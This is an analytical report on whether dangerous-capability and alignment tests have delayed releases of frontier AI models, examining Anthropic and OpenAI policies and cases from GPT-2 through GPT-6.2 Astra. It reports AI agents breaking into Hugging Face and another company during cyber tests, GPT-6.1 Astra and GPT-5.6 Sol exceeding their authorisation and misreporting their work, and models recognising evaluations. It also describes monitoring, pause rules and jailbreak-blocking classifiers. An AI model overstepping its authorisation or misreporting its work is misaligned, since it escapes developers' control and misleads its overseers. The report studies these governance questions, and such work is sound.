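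Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which require a model that crosses the automated AI research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It will then delay until its own safeguards match theirs. If a competitor just has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but won't necessarily delay.

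Neither promise applies when several developers are equally advanced and at least one is careless, which is the case that worries people most. The promises also don't cover a model that could help design a new biological weapon but can't automate AI research. Anthropic itself judges whether it is ahead and how careful its rivals are, and it admits that it often lacks enough information.

One can object that a conditional promise is least useful when rivals are close. That is when a pledge matters most, because a developer under no competitive pressure has little reason to rush. An unconditional pledge could also have given other companies some assurance that Anthropic would not take advantage if they slowed down. The new policy still offers that assurance if all the developers in a group are careful, but one careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from it.

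In Anthropic's defence, the older policy was never quite unconditional, because a footnote allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Openly withdrawing a promise one expects to break also has some merit. Anthropic has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, and would strongly consider doing so even outside the two situations. But this is a statement of intent, and outsiders can't easily tell when Anthropic has failed to act on it.

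To keep up the internal pressure that Painter described, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of safety goals that it grades in public but does not treat as hard commitments. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of these goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how better data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both were useful, but missing them would not have delayed a model's release.

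### What happens when a rival goes first

If-then commitments have had escape clauses from the start. Painter says that METR's original proposal included one for a developer that believes the risk from AI is already intolerable and that pausing would make it worse. The developer could continue, but it would have to tell the authorities, call for government intervention, and make clear to its staff and the public that the danger had become real. It might, for instance, demonstrate the dangerous capability to officials. In 2025, Painter thought these duties needed to be spelled out in more detail. He was already hearing many questions about what a developer should do in this situation, especially since the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its models.

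OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said only that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones.

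Anthropic's current policy keeps much of the METR proposal. If the company goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report.

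An audience member at Painter's talk said the problem with all such clauses is that if one developer defects, the others can too. Each developer may be right that its own model adds little to an existing danger, but if they all reason this way, the least careful company sets the standard for everyone, which Anthropic said it feared. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would slow this down, provided OpenAI can find out what the rival's safeguards are.

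### "Cannot rule out" decisions

An if-then rule also needs a default for unclear results. A developer can treat a model as safe until a test shows that it has crossed a threshold, or treat it as dangerous until there is good evidence that it hasn't. Anthropic moved towards the second default in October 2024, when it began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold.

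The choice of default matters more as tests get easier for the models. Painter says that developers had mostly argued that their models were safe because they were unable to do dangerous things. Evaluators gave a model harder and harder tasks until it failed some, and treated the failures as an upper limit on what it could do. METR once built a set of AI research tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and models did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Painter took this as a sign that models might soon pass even tasks of that length. If a model passes every task, the developer can't use its failures to argue that it is safe, even though it may still be unable to cause real harm because the tests are easier than doing so in practice.

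At that point a developer may decide that it "cannot rule out" that the model has crossed the threshold, and apply the safeguards anyway. This shifts the burden of proof from those who want the safeguards to those who want to release the model without them, who must now show that the model lacks the capability.

In February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to write a case once a model could automate a certain amount of AI research. The case had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how Anthropic had dealt with them. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.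 That report was close to what the threshold would have required.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities and began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran it with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), work involving Astra also had to meet the company's strictest security standard. Some training and testing already did, but a significant number of other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI imposed these restrictions before it had concluded that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, after further tests, it announced that it now believed the model met the threshold.

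The invented example from earlier shows why a developer might hesitate to adopt this default. Suppose the test has become so easy that all 1,000 models pass it. Every model then gets a positive result, so the result carries no information. If the developer treats every positive result as a crossing, it puts safeguards on 950 safe models as well as 50 dangerous ones. Even with $2bn at stake, it would lose money on each $300m delay, although society would gain. The public should therefore usually want the precaution, while the developer will be inclined to take it only when the safeguards are cheap or nearly finished.

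Tests are also less likely to delay a release if the developer already assumes that every new model is dangerous. OpenAI was moving in this direction by December 2025, when Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that it was working on that assumption and strengthening its safeguards. Once those safeguards are standard, the developer can launch on schedule. The public is probably safer than it would be under a rule that waits for proof of danger, but a surprising test score can then cause a delay only if it points to the next threshold up, for which safeguards don't yet exist.

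### OpenAI extends its rules to training

Until summer 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered the release of models in much more detail than their training. That changed after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach beyond the Preparedness Framework and would revise the framework. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. An alignment result can therefore delay a training run even if the model has crossed no capability threshold, a use the if-then commitments of 2023 were not really designed for.

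OpenAI's August rules require it to monitor all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which makes this a "cannot rule out" rule with a very short deadline. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

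On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that they recommend checking whether a model recognises that it is being tested and setting levels of this awareness that would block further progress. They also recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do and hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise its reasoning. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices, so in September they were closer to advice than to rules.

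OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, goes further. It requires a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document, OpenAI is introducing a safety-case process that requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and OpenAI accepts that this will slow its releases. The training environments for its most advanced models will have no live internet access. OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order, so projects don't each have to build their own off switch.

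Internal deployment remains the more exposed stage because OpenAI staff can then give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring than on isolation.

These rules are stricter than the 2025 framework in one important way, since a developer that has to make a safety case can't proceed just because its tests found nothing. But OpenAI still decides whether its own case is good enough. Some of its rules also overlap with legal duties, and a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks the company assesses.

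On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers work this way. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that each developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and would first have to show that it can monitor its systems' behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easier to track than the danger of a cyberattack, but it measures general ability, so a threshold based on it could stop a model in which no evaluator had found a dangerous capability.

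## Which models have been held back, and did test results cause it?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all held back models, citing safety. The evidence that a test result caused the delay is strong when the developer described a specific finding at the time, held back the abilities that worried its testers, and had no other obvious reason to wait. It is weak when the developer had only a general worry or gave its reason years later.

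### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of passable prose, and released only a small version of it. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

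OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 without having found that it could do anything very harmful. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi attributes the delay to general precaution, since OpenAI did not know what the model could do or what effect large amounts of machine-written text would have. He thinks the worry was reasonable at the time, although the model turned out to be harmless.

Tests did more to end this delay than to start it. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the next largest version, which was already public. OpenAI said this result made it more inclined to release the full model, and it had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model, so holding back the original achieved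 little. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, because it had no commercial products in 2019.

Holding back the first Claude had a greater commercial cost. Anthropic finished training the chatbot in the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 staff. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept Claude in internal safety testing because he was so worried about the consequences of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

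Amodei has given two reasons for the wait. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, he said Anthropic delayed the model by roughly six months because it wasn't sure of the model's safety properties and wasn't sure it wanted to start a race. About half of that time came before ChatGPT's release and half after. In a later podcast interview, which NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* reports, he talked mainly about the race. He said that once another company had released a chatbot, the arms race had begun and Anthropic could release its own.

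So a rival's launch ended the hold, and neither account mentions a dangerous ability that testers had found. Testing may explain part of the six months, since uncertainty about a model's safety is a reason to test it for longer. But six months was not an unusual wait at the time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around the end of August 2022 and released it 195 days later, so Anthropic might have needed much of the time even if it had been in a hurry.

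Amodei believes Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay. He told TIME he suspected that delaying was right but that this was "not totally clear-cut". The delay may not have slowed the race much. HotNews.ro's *„Război total”. În culisele luptei pentru putere* relays a Reuters report, confirmed to Reuters by four people familiar with the events, that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman immediately told his staff to speed up their own. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. If the report is right, OpenAI launched earlier partly because of Claude, even though Claude had not been released.

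The story has since become useful to Anthropic. Singh's *Anthropic* describes the founders telling investors, when the company went public in November 2026, that they would make the same decision again. This is a reason to be careful with explanations the company gave years later, though not to doubt that the delay happened.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a dangerous-capability evaluation changing a release. Anthropic described the decision in the model's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

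Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely, because it wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. The model passed, and internal deployment began on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's testers then found that the model could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In one test on part of the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 for the same flaws, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. The model also found a 27-year-old crash bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for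 its security.

Anthropic's testers worried more about Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits than about its ability to find flaws. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine those blocks into a complete attack. They call this skill one of the primary reasons for the restricted release.

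Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported the technical findings the same day. Outside Anthropic, only partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing the world's most important software, got access. Anthropic reasoned that if everyone had the model, its abilities would help attackers as well as defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on sale, and Anthropic's staff went on using Mythos Preview.

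Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the framework did not require the restriction. Alignment tests weren't the reason either, since Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure, though it warned that the model's rare misbehaviour could be very concerning. Executives acted because a test result alarmed them, which is the simplest way a test can affect a release, and they did so without any promise made in advance.

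Willison quotes the terms Anthropic set in April for lifting the restriction. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but it wanted users to have models of that class eventually. Before that, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these first on an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, describes as the first widespread release from the more powerful Mythos class. According to *Behold Mythos!*, classifiers screen every prompt to Fable 5 and flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, or copying the model by training another on its answers. Anthropic admits that these filters are imperfect and can interfere with harmless work. It gave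 a second model, Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Amodei has since claimed a longer delay than the one the public saw. In October 2026 he answered a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was holding back Mythos-class models, which Anthropic first had in February but did not make generally available until June. The article's headline puts the delay at four months.

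The dates are right, but four months overstates the delay. From 24 February to 9 June is 105 days, or about three and a half months, and the model wasn't ready for release for part of that time. Staff got an early version in February, and Anthropic still had to finish the model, test it and send it to outside testers. If the cyber results had been reassuring, the general release would most likely have come around 7 April, when the system card was ready. On that estimate, the delay was about nine weeks, and 15 at most.

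Those nine weeks apply only to the model's general abilities, such as writing software. The public still couldn't use the cyber abilities that caused the restriction, because Fable 5 blocks them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level abilities more broadly despite the risk of cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus criticizes Anthropic's handling of the model. He writes that in April the company called it too dangerous to release and held hushed meetings in Washington, after which its valuation leapt. Two months later, he writes, Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model to anyone who could pay. He is right that the announcement helped Anthropic, and a company short of computing power might also have welcomed a small launch. But Anthropic had said in April that it would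 lift the restriction once it had better safeguards, and Fable 5 came with safeguards against the abilities in question. AISI, which does not profit from Anthropic's valuation, also found a large jump in the model's hacking ability in its own tests.

There is strong evidence that test results caused this delay. Anthropic published a specific finding with its decision to hold the model back, said the finding had led to the decision, and blocked the corresponding abilities when it later released a model of this class. The length of the delay is less certain, because nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have released the model.

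### GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It began to release the model 27 days later, on 3 September. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI had meant to launch, so the actual delay could be shorter or longer than 27 days.

The scores OpenAI published at launch show a large jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, while Sol scored 78.5%. On a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, Astra also found two zero-day flaws on its own during testing, and OpenAI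 reported them to the makers of the software.

OpenAI used the delay to strengthen its security, monitoring and controls, according to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. At launch the model refused advanced cyber tasks, such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit (working code that proves an attacker could use a flaw). OpenAI planned to give vetted security specialists fuller access in stages. Paying ChatGPT users would get the model's other capabilities within days.

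There is strong evidence that test results caused these limits on cyber tasks. OpenAI blocked the kind of ability that its testers had measured, and its safety framework required safeguards at that level.

The evidence that test results caused the postponement is only moderate, because OpenAI had another reason to slow down. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. Standart notes that the models involved in the break-in were unrelated to Astra. But OpenAI needed better containment and monitoring for any model it was working on, so the break-in might have delayed Astra even if Astra had been poor at hacking.

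Alignment tests may have made Astra's launch easier. OpenAI built an internal test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in and ran it without the usual protections. The Insider reports that Astra never exceeded its authorisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its own in 48% of cases.

OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol and its sister models throughout the delay. It had released them a little under two months before Astra, so its customers still got a new flagship quickly.

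In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the company had delayed the launch of Muse, its main model, over safety and security concerns. He said this while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. One possible cause is an accident that Meta disclosed in August, though this link is a guess. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that a misconfiguration let Muse reach the internet during a cyber test run by the start-up Irregular, and that Muse hacked another company. The Muse delay is weak evidence for anything without a specific finding, an original launch date or a known length.

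### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its "scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

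Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, explains the first shortcoming in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He says that a model with a goal to reach isn't free to do whatever would get it there. This was his interpretation, because OpenAI had not explained what it meant. The second shortcoming amounts to deception if the model misreports what it did, and it makes the first harder to detect.

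Both findings are about how the model behaves. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity, so a dangerous capability did not by itself rule out a release. This case therefore supports using alignment tests to delay models, but it provides little evidence about whether dangerous-capability evaluations delay them.

The decision also looks like the outcome Larsen and colleagues hoped safety staff could win. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout over concerns its own researchers had raised, and that the company had to weigh the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

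OpenAI lost fairly little by this decision. It gave up an upgrade, but its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was new and stayed on sale. It also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the same generation, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares with its successor. As in the invented example from earlier, a bad result is more likely to change the decision when the developer loses little by waiting. A developer whose current model is under a month old loses less than one whose customers are leaving for a rival.

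OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026), 50 days after it shelved the earlier version. The test results may not have caused the whole delay. During the same period, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after a separate incident, and according to Bloomberg it resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

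It's hard to tell whether OpenAI fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's problems in GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A similar problem was one of the two reasons OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring.

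However, the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, and the new model could still be much better than the version OpenAI scrapped. OpenAI may have required roughly that a new version be no worse overall than the model already on sale. That would be a sensible rule for a cautious company, but a weak one if the model on sale isn't safe enough. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes an unchanged score to mean that OpenAI is losing ground.

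The evidence that test results caused the cancellation is fairly strong. OpenAI immediately gave a specific reason, a newspaper reported the month of the planned launch, and a company trying to hide an ordinary delay would be unlikely to cancel a finished model. The evidence is weaker than in the Mythos case because OpenAI disclosed so little. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model and compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he also told Science Media Centre that the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

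### Anthropic's three delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for the AI industry to slow down and described three decisions at Anthropic that are easy to confuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for example, treats the pause in releases and the six-week delay as one decision, although the delay applies to the training of a later model.

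The first decision was to pause the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Johnson quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. That finding was about the safeguards, not the models. Even a developer that already assumes its next model will be dangerous, as OpenAI did by December 2025, can delay a launch because a test shows that its safeguards are too weak.

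Amodei did not say when the pause would end, only that Anthropic first had to improve the classifiers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its top-of-the-line Mythos and Fable models. The evidence that test results caused the pause is moderate, because Amodei named a specific finding and a matching remedy but gave no scores or original launch dates.

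Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. It limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Developers rarely announce such restrictions, and this one went well beyond the 24 hours for which Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from most of its staff. But it is unclear from Amodei's description whether a test result caused the delay. Anthropic may have found something worrying, or it may simply not have finished testing.

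The third decision was to delay pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic moved the start for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

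No test of the new model can have caused Anthropic's training delay, because the model did not exist yet. Tests of earlier models could have, but Amodei pointed to no such result. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports him saying that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the delay. Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work. It was setting up new computing systems to protect the weights, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it moved more than 100 additional technical staff to safety-related projects.

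METR had estimated a few weeks earlier, after looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Amodei did not give this estimate as the reason for the delay, although such a finding could well make a chief executive want to slow down. The estimate also measures the speed of progress, not a dangerous ability. The pretraining delay is therefore weak evidence that test results delay models.

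He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair if the model launches six weeks later as a result. The delay to the launch may be shorter if the extra staff and systems speed up later stages of the work, or if the new computing systems wouldn't have been ready in November anyway.

### What the sceptics say

Sceptics also object that the pretraining delay was not news. Anthropic had disclosed it in the prospectus for its share sale before Amodei presented it in his essay as one of the company's voluntary steps. This makes the delay look less like a new sacrifice, but the prospectus is better evidence than the essay that the delay is real, because investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus.

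Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI. Many things can move a share price, so the rise doesn't show that Amodei wrote the essay to please investors. But investors didn't punish the company for announcing a delay, which weakens the argument that such announcements cost a company enough to prove its sincerity.

Outsiders still can't check the original launch dates, which is the most serious problem. Even for GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned month became public only with the news that OpenAI had dropped it. Barez welcomed that decision but wanted a way to find out how companies make such decisions, and independent oversight so that these decisions don't depend on a voluntary process. Developers could make a simple improvement by giving an outside assessor their planned launch date before testing starts. They could still change the date, and the assessor could later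 confirm whether and when it had moved.

Developers also choose when to talk about their delays. Amodei listed the Mythos hold while defending Anthropic against a critic, and Zuckerberg cited the Muse delay while arguing against a slowdown. This probably makes the known cases look better than they were. On the other hand, the public list could be missing some of the most ordinary cases, because a developer that quietly puts off a launch after a bad test has little reason to tell its competitors.

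Other sceptics accept that the delays happened but doubt that they matter much. Denis Newman-Griffis, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, told Science Media Centre that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see, and that governments should set enforceable limits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi questions Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, because he sees no explanation of how Amodei would come to realise this. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

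The 2026 delays were short. Nine weeks passed before the public got a model of the Mythos class, 50 days before OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, and 27 days between the Astra warning and the launch. In all three cases the developer kept selling its previous models, which limited what it lost by waiting. This is roughly what we would expect if test results change decisions mainly when the developer loses little by waiting. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if a bad result left it with nothing competitive to sell.

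| Case | What the developer found | What it held back, and for how long | Evidence that a test result caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | No specific danger, only a general fear of misuse | Full model, almost nine months | Weak |
| First Claude (2022–23) | No known dangerous ability; doubts about safety and fear of a race | First release, about six months | Weak |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Ability to find flaws in major software and build complete attacks | General release of a model of this class, about nine weeks (15 at most) | Strong |
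| GPT-6 Astra, launch (2026) | Possible Critical cyber capability | General release, 27 days from warning to launch; original date unknown | Moderate, because of the Hugging Face break-in |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber functions (2026) | Critical cyber capability | Advanced cyber tasks, withheld at launch from all but vetted users | Strong |
| Meta's Muse (2026) | Unspecified safety and security concerns | Launch, length unknown | Weak |
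| GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Overstepping its authority and reporting poorly on its work | Cancelled; successor came 50 days later | Fairly strong, but for alignment tests |
| Anthropic's new models (November 2026) | Misuse classifiers below the required standard | General release, no end date given | Moderate, but for tests of safeguards |
| Anthropic's internal deployment (2026) | Not stated | Full use by staff, length unknown | Weak |
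| Anthropic's next pretraining run (November 2026) | No test result or incident cited | Start of training, at least six weeks | Weak |

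## When have worrying results left the release date unchanged?

OpenAI and Anthropic have often responded to a worrying test result by adding safeguards and releasing the model with no announced delay. They did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Each was the first model for which its developer used a stricter set of safeguards. The next such step was OpenAI's first use of its Critical level, for GPT-6 Astra, and it came with an announced delay.

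In all three earlier cases, the developer could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but had no proof that it had. A developer can also put off a launch without telling anyone, so some of these models might have come out sooner if the tests had gone better.

### Three launches with new safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the protections it had designed for models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some weapons-related tasks. Some outside testers also reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. On launch day, Anthropic was still working out whether the model needed ASL-3, and said it might remove the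 protections if it didn't.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's protections. It also introduced more than 100 security controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit would slow down a thief copying them and give Anthropic a better chance of noticing.

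Anthropic itself judged that these measures met its standard. It expected the first version to have flaws, and people it had invited to attack the classifiers had already found a few jailbreaks that might work. Anthropic said it had identified fixes for them.

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed test results. The model scored below the median PhD scientist at finding errors in laboratory protocols. But when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven outside experts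 who tried the model at OpenAI's request thought it could reduce days of research to minutes for people with laboratory experience, although some of its mistakes could set such people back by months.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and set up systems that flag suspicious requests for experts to review. OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique on an AI safety forum, objected that OpenAI hadn't said whether it had the security controls that its framework requires at the High level, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to check such a claim anyway.

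GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for instance, carry out a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests the company used as warning signs: capture-the-flag puzzles, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, and a cyber range. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the required score on all three. OpenAI considered these scores necessary for the High level but not proof of it, partly because the range had no defenders.

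The new model was only slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on some of these tests. GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the High level because it was not consistent enough. On the web benchmark OpenAI used to measure consistency, the new model scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so if it tested both models the same way, the difference was about three attempts out of 102. A model's rating can therefore depend more on where the threshold is set than on how much the model has improved.

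OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also uses classifiers to look for suspicious activity and sends risky requests to GPT-5.2, which is worse at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave vetted users more access to the advanced abilities. OpenAI seems to have withheld full access from outside software developers at first, which would make this partly a restricted release.

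After these first cases, companies routinely released models with worrying labels. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology the month after it did so for ChatGPT agent, and later did the same for other models in the GPT-5 family. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 at CB-1, its newer name for the threshold on known chemical and biological weapons. By then the company had been using ASL-3 protections for 16 months. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the protections are good enough.

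### GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside its task

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a worrying finding about its behaviour, although the model's hacking ability had contributed to a delay. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after the release began, AISI published results from its tests of a pre-release version. AISI ran the tests in a simulation and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

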